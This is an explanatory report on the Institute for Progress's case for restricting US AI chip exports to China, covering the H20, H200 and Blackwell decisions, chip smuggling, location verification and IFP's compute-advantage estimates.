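# The Institute for Progress on US Export Controls for AI Chips to China

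## The Institute for Progress and the rules on selling AI chips to China

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington that works on innovation policy. Since 2025 it has argued that the United States should not sell advanced AI chips to China, and should tighten US export limits on the machines China needs to make its own chips. Building and running AI takes enormous computing power, or "compute". American companies have far more of it than Chinese ones, and IFP thinks chip sales would give away much of that lead.

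Many people in Washington hold this view. IFP probably got attention because it put numbers on it and showed how it calculated them, often while the government was deciding about a particular chip. Other groups then used the numbers. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an assessment of the government's January 2026 licensing policy by another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses IFP's figure for China's yearly chip output.

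Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded IFP in 2022. It describes itself as non-partisan, and its stated mission is to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future. Much of its work, including on science funding, skilled immigration and construction permits, is unrelated to China. IFP is a nonprofit funded by philanthropy. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which also spends heavily on reducing the risks of AI.

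IFP's main writers on chips are Saif Khan, Georgia Adamson, Tao Burga and Tim Fist, who directs its work on emerging technology. Under President Biden, Khan worked on technology and national security at the White House and advised the Secretary of Commerce on critical technologies. Those two offices shaped the chip controls of 2022 to early 2025, so Khan knows the rules firsthand but is also defending a policy he worked on.

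### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, which a computer must multiply and add an enormous number of times to produce an answer. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at once, while an AI chip does many thousands. Developers use AI chips for training, which builds the model by adjusting its numbers over weeks or months, and for inference, which runs the model for its users. The two now overlap, because developers also use inference during training to have models generate data and attempt practice problems.

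The two chip properties that matter most in this dispute are processing speed and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. US rules measure processing speed as "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a strong chip of its older Hopper generation, scores about 15,800. Training depends mostly on processing speed, while inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read through much of the model again for each new piece of text. Chipmakers therefore mount expensive high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance but more memory bandwidth.

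No single chip trains a leading model, however, so companies link tens of thousands of them into a cluster, where each chip does a share of the work and constantly exchanges results with the rest. The number of chips and the speed of the links between them therefore both matter. A buyer with weaker chips can make up for much of the difference by using more of them, but this costs more money, uses more electricity and loses more time to communication. This is why the debate over exports is so often about how many chips China gets as well as which ones.

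### From the first controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced the first broad chip rules in October 2022. The rules barred unlicensed sales to China of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, and also covered equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia stayed within the letter of the rules by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

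BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November. The new test measured total processing performance and performance density, meaning performance relative to the size of the chip, so slower links no longer exempted a chip from the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20. Because the rule limited processing but not memory, Nvidia reduced the chip's processing performance and kept its memory.

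In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to all of China. In the same package, it extended the equipment controls and added 140 more Chinese entities to its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The H20 stayed on sale, although it came with high-bandwidth memory already mounted on it.

The most ambitious rule, the AI diffusion rule of 15 January 2025, came in the last week of the Biden administration. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips, or the use of chips, through third countries, and it sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy freely. Most other countries faced licences and a cap on total computing power, with an easier path for data centres that Washington had approved in advance. China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused licences. The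 Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's stated reasons, on its *News and Updates* (2026) page, were that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of countries by ranking them second.

The same administration had just tightened the rules on China directly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, a step that IFP supported. In July Nvidia announced that the government would let sales resume, and in August BIS approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. After Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, Beijing raised security concerns about the chip.

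Nvidia then hoped to sell China a reduced version of Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper. Press reports called this version the B30A. In early November 2025 President Trump said that the most advanced Blackwell chips were not for other countries, and the B30A did not go ahead. On 8 December he allowed sales of the H200 instead. The H200 is a Hopper chip with the same processing performance as the H100 and faster memory. On the government's own measure, it is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20.

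BIS turned that announcement into a licensing policy on 13 January 2026. It had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial. Under the new policy, it would judge each application on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 in processing performance and below 6,500 gigabytes per second in memory bandwidth. The seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The policy also caps shipments of any chip to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

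Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the policy by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. IAPS thought the conditions were close to unenforceable. BIS cannot see chip factories' order books, and it has little power over a Chinese data centre once the chips have arrived. IAPS estimated the initial cap at about 900,000 H200s, a figure from the Center for a New American Security, and said this equalled about two years of Chinese chip production. Based on IFP's range of estimates for that production, it could equal anywhere from one and a half to four years.

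### What reached China in 2026

Nvidia has shipped far fewer H200 chips to China than the United States has approved. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies as buyers by July 2026, including Tencent and ByteDance. Kessler told a House committee on 14 July that "very few" H200s had shipped. Shipments increased slightly in August. Citing the Financial Times, Reuters reported in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, out of up to 100,000 that the United States had cleared for each company.

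Those 20,000 chips are a tenth of what the two companies had permission to buy, and about 2 percent of IAPS's estimate of the cap. The Chinese government kept the number low. According to the same report, it wanted the companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers would have room to grow.

In August, Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China even as the first chips shipped, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing, lists the same assumption for the following quarter. These forecasts do not prove that shipments stopped, since a cautious company leaves out income it cannot rely on. The sums are also small for Nvidia. IAPS's estimate of the tariff revenue implies a price of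 about $30,000 per H200, so 20,000 of them would bring in about $600 million, compared with the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for a single quarter.

### The November rule and Congress

The biggest change of 2026 was about renting chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often use them over the internet, in data centres in countries such as Singapore or Malaysia. On 16 November the government released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. It has been in force since 19 November.

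Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, or 200 of Nvidia's B300, its 2025 Blackwell flagship, which is a small cluster for AI training. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

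The rule also requires a licence for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass the chips on. American companies that report what they ship are exempt. The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a design from a little-known customer is not a restricted AI chip. It also formally removes the diffusion rule, eighteen months after BIS announced its repeal, though the new licence requirement for the five countries is much like one the administration had dropped.

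In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a 5 December article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire welcomed the rule and described it as a prohibition on large-scale renting by China. That is a bit too strong, because BIS will review applications case by case, and how much the rule restricts depends on the licences BIS grants.

The rule appeared during the controversy over Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to McGuire, Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which suppliers shipped without licences because the company was not Chinese on paper. Investigators have not yet established whether Nvidia knew that Megaspeed was a front or that chips were going on to China. The controversy surely added pressure for a rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had expected parts of this one anyway.

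On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, was just as critical. Huang accepted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had followed the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He did not say how many chips had been smuggled, which McGuire considers the most important question the hearing could have settled. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

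McGuire expected Congress to pass three measures before the end of the year, and he named two of them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the restrictions on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months, so that no president could lift them by changing licensing policy. The MATCH Act would ban all exports to China of the Dutch company ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips. McGuire supports tighter controls, and neither bill had cleared Congress when he made this forecast.

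Two other bills address issues raised by the Megaspeed affair. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include some form of location verification, to check that they are still in the country their maker sold them to. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over renting chips through the cloud, and so a firmer legal basis for the regulation it has now begun. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

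## Why IFP wanted the H20 blocked and enforcement tightened

IFP thought the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 were right to try to keep China from building leading AI models on the best American chips, but that the government wrote and fixed the rules too slowly. IFP made this judgement in hindsight, in the spring of 2025, when it was already clear what Chinese companies had bought in the meantime.

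IFP's April 2025 report on the H20 describes several of these purchases. Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023 and could sell it for nearly seven months before the government ordered a halt. News of the coming limits on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before BIS imposed them in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Huawei also used shell companies to buy more than two million processor dies, the silicon that does a chip's calculations, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Those purchases violated existing US rules, so the failure was in enforcement.

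Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 rules, is more favourable to BIS. It credits the agency with recognising the flaws in its first thresholds and substantially revising them within a year. Both views can be right, because a year is fast for a regulator but too slow to keep up with Nvidia, which announced the H800 five months after the first rules came out. IFP wanted a technical team inside government, ideally at the AI Safety Institute, to warn officials earlier.

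### The case against the H20

The H20 was legal to export to China because the 2023 thresholds did not count memory. IFP accepted that when BIS wrote the thresholds, inference was only a small part of building leading models.

By 2025 that had changed. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 improved their answers by reasoning at length first, which takes a lot of inference. Developers were also using inference in training, both to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at practice problems. IFP concluded that a chip that runs models well now also helps build them. It added that AI researchers could see this coming almost a year earlier, which would be the spring of 2024, still some months after BIS had set the thresholds.

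IFP put the H20 about 20 percent ahead of the banned H100 at inference, based on a November 2023 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The H20's memory bandwidth is also about 20 percent higher, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35, which suggests that the advantage applies to work limited by memory bandwidth. IFP later explained in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that during inference a chip first processes the user's input, which depends mainly on processing performance, and then generates the output, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. With its weak processor, the H20 should be much slower at reading a long document, but it does better at producing a long chain of reasoning, the kind of work IFP was worried about.

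The report was prompted by an order from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for at least $16 billion worth of H20s, which the news site The Information reported in early April 2025. At roughly $12,000 each, this comes to 1.33 million chips, more H20s than China already had. IFP called the order over six times the size of Colossus, the 200,000-chip cluster at Elon Musk's xAI that was then the world's largest, but that comparison counts chips. The order's total processing performance was about equal to that of Colossus, because it takes between six and seven H20s to match one H100.

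IFP did not think Huawei could fill the gap if the United States blocked H20 sales to China. Huawei's newest chip, the 910C, reportedly had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and the company had stockpiled parts for only around a million of them. Nvidia could sell everything it made, so producing the H20 reduced the factory capacity available for American buyers' chips.

### The supercomputer calculation

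IFP argued that BIS could stop the order without writing a new rule. Existing regulations prohibit the export of even fairly weak chips to China if they will go into a "supercomputer". The regulations define this as any system that reaches 200 petaflops in single precision (200,000 trillion calculations per second on 32-bit numbers) within a space of 41,600 cubic feet.

IFP put the H20's speed at 74 trillion calculations per second, so 2,703 of them reach the limit. In a standard layout, these chips fill 338 servers in 85 racks and take up about 15,300 cubic feet including the aisles, well within the space in the definition. Dividing 1.33 million chips by 2,703 gives just over 493, so the three buyers would have had to split the order among almost 500 separate clusters to stay legal. AI companies normally build a few large clusters instead.

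However, the figure of 74 trillion is questionable because it is the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia number format that is less precise than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. IFP's report lists 44 trillion for ordinary 32-bit numbers, which fits the wording of the regulation better. Using that figure raises the limit to about 4,500 chips and lowers the number of clusters to about 290. On a literal reading, a company could perhaps also have stayed legal by spacing its racks further apart, since the definition depends on volume. Even so, it is hard to believe that the three companies would have gone to this trouble with all 1.33 million chips.

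IFP also argued that Tencent had probably already built an illegal supercomputer, but the evidence for this is weaker. Tencent's public code for its Hunyuan-Large model includes instructions for using H20s, but only for fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. IFP cited an outside analysis as confirmation that Tencent had trained the model on H20s. Training reportedly required 3.5 trillion trillion calculations, and IFP estimated that this would have taken four to nine months, probably closer to nine, if Tencent had stayed within the legal limit with 2,703 H20s. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in less than two months, so IFP thought Tencent had probably used a bigger cluster.

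A footnote in the same report instead gives 67 to 151 days for a cluster of about 4,500 chips, the limit when calculated from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Under that limit, Tencent could have trained the model legally in about five months, even if it got only 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. Tencent has not disclosed how long training took. IFP called a breach "very likely" in one place, but the evidence better supports its wording elsewhere, that Tencent "may have" trained the model on H20s.

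Suspicion was probably enough for IFP's purpose, though. Under the regulations, an exporter "knows" of a violation if it is aware of a high probability of one, and it must investigate warning signs. IFP wanted BIS to send Nvidia an "is-informed" letter saying that the sale probably broke the rules, which would stop the sale at once.

Shortly after IFP published the report, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the H20 on supercomputer grounds. IFP had correctly identified the legal tool, but it probably did not cause the decision, since press reports had already suggested that officials had restrictions ready. The government relented in July. IFP later estimated that Nvidia made about 460,000 H20s in all of 2025, roughly a third of the number the three companies had reportedly ordered.

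### A limit on memory

For the longer term, IFP proposed two ways to bring memory into the rules. BIS could restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with the types of high-bandwidth memory it already restricts when sold separately. Or it could add memory bandwidth to the properties it measures, which would make the limit easier to adjust as technology changes.

IFP had responded to a White House request for ideas a month earlier with *An Action Plan for American Leadership in AI* (2025), which recommended that BIS restrict data-centre chips whose high-bandwidth memory provides more than 2 terabytes per second. This limit was well below the H20's bandwidth but above the 1.6 terabytes per second that IFP gave for the best Chinese chip.

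By October, IFP put the bandwidth of Huawei's 910C at 3.2 terabytes per second in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The March figure was probably for the older 910B, since a 910C combines two 910B dies and has twice the bandwidth. The H20 has more bandwidth than either, so the argument for blocking it still holds. The proposed limit is harder to defend, because it would have stopped American companies from selling China chips with less bandwidth than Huawei's own. IFP could reply that Huawei makes very few 910Cs, but then the case for the limit depends on how many chips China can produce, which a bandwidth figure doesn't measure.

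BIS began measuring memory bandwidth in its January 2026 policy on the H200, but it set the limit at more than three times IFP's number and used that limit to decide which chips it would consider for sale to China.

### Shell companies and conditional controls

IFP mainly criticised how the AI diffusion rule treated small orders. The rule restricted large sales to most countries, but a company there could still receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, or the equivalent in other chips, without a licence, and there was no limit on the total for each country. IFP calculated that smugglers could therefore set up 60 shell companies and import 100,000 H100s, as many as the largest data centres of the time contained.

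In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, IFP's Tao Burga proposed cutting the annual limit from 1,700 chips per company to 200 in countries that BIS suspected of being smuggling routes, such as Malaysia, Singapore and India. Companies there could still buy up to 1,700 if BIS had certified that the chips had security features against smuggling or misuse. The chipmaker would have to prove that these features worked, and BIS could withdraw the certification if someone defeated them.

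With the lower limit, importing 100,000 chips would take 500 shell companies. Burga wrote that smugglers can set one up for as little as a few thousand dollars, so 500 might cost a couple of million. At the prices he used, 100,000 H100s were worth about $2.5 billion. Smuggling would still be profitable, but investigators should find it easier to notice 500 new companies that all order AI chips.

Burga proposes that BIS announce in advance which features would earn a chip easier treatment, so that chipmakers have a commercial reason to develop them. Burga cites as precedent a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The big American cloud companies now offer and advertise encryption that meets that standard.

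IFP seems to think the harms of a ban are worth accepting in China and mostly avoidable elsewhere, which would reconcile this proposal with its hard line on the H20. In its March 2025 response, IFP warned that broad bans could make American companies less competitive and, in the long run, push global supply chains away from American technology. Nvidia's supporters say much the same about China. But IFP also called for a ban on the H20 in that response, and Burga ruled out sales of even certified chips to China and Russia because a determined government could probably defeat the security features. Burga's version would only have tightened the limits on chips without those features, without loosening any existing control.

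The diffusion rule and the exemption are gone, but part of the idea has returned. The November 2026 rule requires licences for five countries, four of which were on Burga's list, and American companies don't need a licence if they report what they ship. But this condition applies to the seller's paperwork and gives chipmakers no reason to change their chips.

All of these schemes need officials to run them. IFP wanted Congress to grant BIS the extra $32 million it had requested for 2025, which IFP put at about a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter. One shipment of smuggled chips was worth almost twice the agency's annual budget for enforcing export controls. IFP also suggested that BIS charge for some licences and pay whistleblowers out of the fines it collects. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes heavy staff turnover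 at BIS, a long government shutdown and slower licensing, along with a renewed focus on enforcement.

### How much gets through

Critics of the controls argue that too many chips get past them for the controls to be worthwhile. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and lists smuggling among the reasons.

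The leaks are large. IFP uses an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The estimate is not independent of IFP, because IFP's Tim Fist works with the center and co-wrote *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* there with a researcher from IAPS (Grunewald and Fist 2025). But journalists have found similar amounts. The Financial Times traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China within three months of 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) cites a February 2026 Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

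Prosecutors have also brought bigger cases. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for DeepSeek, and American prosecutors pursued people who had tried to smuggle H100s and H200s. On 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the three allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia between 2024 and 2025, using false documents and dummy equipment to satisfy auditors. If a server with eight H200s costs $400,000 to $500,000, as IFP reported, that sum would buy 40,000 to 50,000 chips. Days later, the authorities arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. These are still allegations, but they make an estimate of 140,000 chips in a year look plausible.

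The legal rules still matter despite smuggling on this scale. If the 140,000 chips were H100s, as IFP assumes, they had about as much processing performance as the million H20s that Nvidia made for China in the same year, but the H20s had more than eight times as much total memory bandwidth. China therefore got about as much from smuggling as from legal H20 purchases for training, while the legal purchases mattered far more for inference. This supports IFP's case for blocking the H20, but also critics who say that a ban without better enforcement would still let many smuggled chips reach China.

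### Checking where the chips are

Burga told AI Frontiers, for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. IFP's main answer is location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which uses a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity in the reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 1,500 kilometres away.

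Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the software update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 a year each. At 500 servers, that would be $12.5 million a year, which is little compared with the sums in the smuggling cases above.

Nvidia objects that its chips should contain no "kill switches" or back doors, and worries that foreign customers will stop trusting the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the trade group TechNet called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "burdensome" and asked Congress to have their feasibility reviewed first. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required feature could give attackers a way in.

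Burga's reply on privacy is convincing, because the signal carries no customer data and places a chip only within an area tens to hundreds of miles across. IFP also said in March 2025 that security features should not include insecure back doors or kill switches. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill states that it does not require a kill switch. But Burga's certification scheme goes further than the bill. It would also reward chips that run on a renewable operating licence and slow down sharply if someone revokes it, which a foreign buyer could reasonably call a kill switch.

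Smugglers could also try to defeat the check by taking the chips offline, but Burga points out that the lack of a response would itself alert BIS. Or they could extract a chip's secret key and have a machine in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. Burga thinks this would be very difficult to do for thousands of chips, and perhaps feasible only for a government with physical access to them. To address this risk, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify chips by tiny differences in their hardware instead, a method that has worked in small tests. Still, the check only has to be better than what BIS has now. In the Super Micro case, dummy equipment allegedly fooled the auditors, but it would fail this check because it has no key.

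IFP took its position on the Chip Security Act in October 2025, when it cited the bill as an example of enforcement strong enough to stop smuggling. Burga was less optimistic, writing that no security measure is foolproof. The proposal has since moved closer to what both IFP and the industry had asked for. In June 2026, the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, drafted an amendment that begins with a government assessment of possible security features and of incentives for chipmakers to adopt them (Huizenga, 2026).

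In 2026 IFP turned to the enforcement of H200 licences. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) suggests questions BIS could ask applicants about prices and waiting times to find out whether a sale to China would take chips from American buyers.

Location checks don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Chips rented in a Malaysian data centre pass every check because they never leave Malaysia. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that renting could increase the computing power available to China by at least 60 percent in 2026. The November rule is the first serious attempt to limit such renting, and it will be difficult to enforce. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that cloud controls would depend on technically robust enforcement and on settling what counts as an export when a customer only rents a chip. Industry groups and some foreign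 governments were already resisting such controls.

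## IFP's estimates of what Blackwell and H200 sales would give China

By October 2025 Washington was debating whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a much stronger chip than the H20. On 25 October IFP published an estimate of how much of the American lead in compute would remain after such sales. It published a similar estimate for the H200 on 7 December, a day before President Trump allowed sales of that chip.

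Both reports focus on one ratio, which IFP calls the compute advantage. It is the compute US companies obtain from 2026's chip production, divided by the compute Chinese companies obtain from it. An advantage of 31x means US companies get 31 times as much.

### Half the chip for half the price

The B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to press reports, the B30A would have one die and four stacks, giving it half the performance for about half the price. It would still have more than 12 times the H20's processing performance. IFP argued that halving the chip would achieve little, because a Chinese company could buy twice as many and link them. The important measure for a cluster is price-performance, the performance a buyer gets per dollar.

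IFP estimated that matching a B300 cluster with B30As would cost about 1.24 times as much. It put a server with eight B300s at $530,000 and one with eight B30As at $293,000, so two B30A servers cost about 1.1 times as much as one B300 server. They also need twice the networking equipment and about 0.8 times the energy. Servers make up 71 percent of the cost of a typical training cluster, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, so the overall ratio is 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8, or 1.24.

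IFP puts this extra cost at "around 20%", though it is closer to a quarter, and thinks the Chinese government could easily cover it. IFP used a rumoured price for the B30A and guessed the server prices from those of the H200 and H20, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on either estimate. If the two B30A servers cost 1.3 times as much as the B300 server, the whole cluster would still cost less than 40 percent more.

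### How many chips each country makes

To add up different chips, IFP converts them into B300-equivalents by dividing each chip's total processing performance by the B300's score of 60,000. An H100 counts as slightly more than a quarter of a B300, and a Huawei 910C as a fifth.

IFP expected US companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, mostly in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. It first estimated from Nvidia's expected sales and prices that the company made 2.31 million in 2025. It then assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during 2026, which would require Nvidia to make another 4.34 million. Nvidia uses 63 percent of the TSMC packaging capacity that nearly all American AI chips need, so IFP divided 4.34 million by 0.63 to get the industry total. The forecast has held up reasonably well, since it implies that Nvidia's output would grow by 88 percent,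 and the company's revenue in the autumn of 2026 was about double that of a year earlier.

The Chinese figure, 167,000 B300-equivalents, is much less certain. IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's production in 2026, 62,000 from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg, to get 111,000. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half from 2025, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by two thirds. IFP then multiplied the average by 1.5, because the brokerage Bernstein had estimated that China's other chip designers together made half as much as Huawei in 2025.

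IFP had good reasons to expect low Chinese chip production. It estimated that the United States and its partners could make 35 to 38 times as many advanced processor wafers as China in 2025, after adjusting for quality. Only 5 to 20 percent of the chips made in Chinese factories were reportedly usable, compared with 60 to 80 percent for Blackwell. Memory was even scarcer, with China expected to make only enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 275,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. To reach 167,000 B300-equivalents, Chinese companies would need to use up stockpiled Korean memory or smuggle more in.

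One of IFP's sources for Chinese wafer capacity is a private conversation with a market research firm, which outsiders cannot check. This is a limited problem because the figure of 167,000 comes from published forecasts, but those forecasts are mostly models of factory capacity. When IFP wrote, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Korea, so nobody had shown that China was making these chips in volume.

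A later estimate is somewhat higher. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total compute output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Applied to IFP's forecast for Nvidia, that ratio gives about 174,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei alone and 260,000 for China as a whole.

### The calculation

IFP lists its assumptions and results but doesn't write out a formula. This reconstruction reproduces all nine of the results in the Blackwell report:

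advantage = 0.75 × (P − kX) / (C + X)

P is US production, C is Chinese production, and X is the number of chips that China buys or smuggles, all in B300-equivalents. IFP uses 0.75 because it assumes that US companies get three quarters of the American chips that don't go to China, and companies in partner countries get the rest. k is 0 if chipmakers can expand production to serve China, in which case American buyers lose nothing, and 1 if they can't, in which case each chip for China leaves one fewer for everybody else.

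With no sales or smuggling, X is zero and the advantage is 31x (0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000). If China smuggles 4 percent of US production, X is 276,000 and China's total rises to 443,000. The advantage then falls to 11.7x if supply can expand.

In the most extreme case, supply is fixed and every US chipmaker sells to China, which buys 45 percent of production, or 3.1 million B300-equivalents. US companies then get three quarters of the remaining 3.79 million, or 2.84 million. China has 3.27 million, 1.1 times as many as US companies.

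The last column of the table shows what happens if China makes three times as many chips as IFP expected, again assuming that supply can expand.

| What China gets | B300-equivalents | US advantage, supply expands | US advantage, supply fixed | Chinese output tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 31x | 31x | 10.3x |
| 4% of US chips, smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7x | 11.2x | 6.7x |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned chips | 1.13 million | 4.0x | 3.3x | 3.2x |
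| 45% of Nvidia's planned chips | 1.95 million | 2.4x | 1.7x | 2.1x |
| 45% of all planned US chips | 3.10 million | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x | 1.4x |

Tripling the assumed Chinese chip output cuts the US lead without sales from 31x to about 10x. It hardly changes the lead with large sales, because most of China's chips would then be American. IFP's warning that large sales would leave a small lead is therefore fairly robust, but its estimate of how much the United States would lose by selling is not, because it depends on the size of the lead without sales.

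The starting point matters for the same reason. IFP's summary compares a 31x US lead with one of "less than 4x", but the lead would be 31x only if no chips were smuggled. If it starts at the more realistic 11.7x, selling a quarter of Nvidia's planned output would shrink it about threefold, which is still a large drop but smaller than the eightfold one in the summary.

IFP's text also contains a wording error. For the case in which all US chipmakers sell and supply can expand, it gives 31 percent as both China's share of the planned chips and its share of revenue. But the published 1.6x advantage requires China to buy extra chips equal to 45 percent of the planned number, which is 31 percent of the expanded total (45 out of 145). If China bought only 31 percent of the planned number, the advantage would be 2.2x. The 1.6x result is consistent with the other cases.

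### Is 4 percent the right figure for smuggling?

IFP based its 4 percent figure on the estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If these were H100s, they were equivalent to 37,000 of the 923,000 B300-equivalents the US produced that year. IFP assumed that smugglers would take the same share in 2026. Because production had grown more than sevenfold, that share would be equivalent to over a million H100s in one year.

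That seems high next to the research group Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all years up to the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Feith (2026) cited Epoch's estimate to the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream*.

A newer figure, however, makes IFP's 276,000 for 2026 look quite possible. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At the power ratings IFP uses for servers, that is about 310,000 B300-equivalents if the chips were all H200s, and nearly 800,000 if they were all B300s. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is probably a running total, so it doesn't give a yearly rate.

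### The H200, an older chip that still matters

In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips such as the H200, according to IFP. Companies had typically kept using a generation of chips to train leading models for about four years, so IFP expected the H200 to remain useful throughout 2026 and perhaps longer.

Comparing the H200 with Blackwell chips is harder than comparing two Blackwell chips, because the two generations support different number formats. A chip can store each number in a model in 16 bits, 8 bits (a format called FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. Huawei chips and Hopper chips, including the H200, can calculate in FP8 but not in FP4. The B300, a Blackwell chip, can do both and is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

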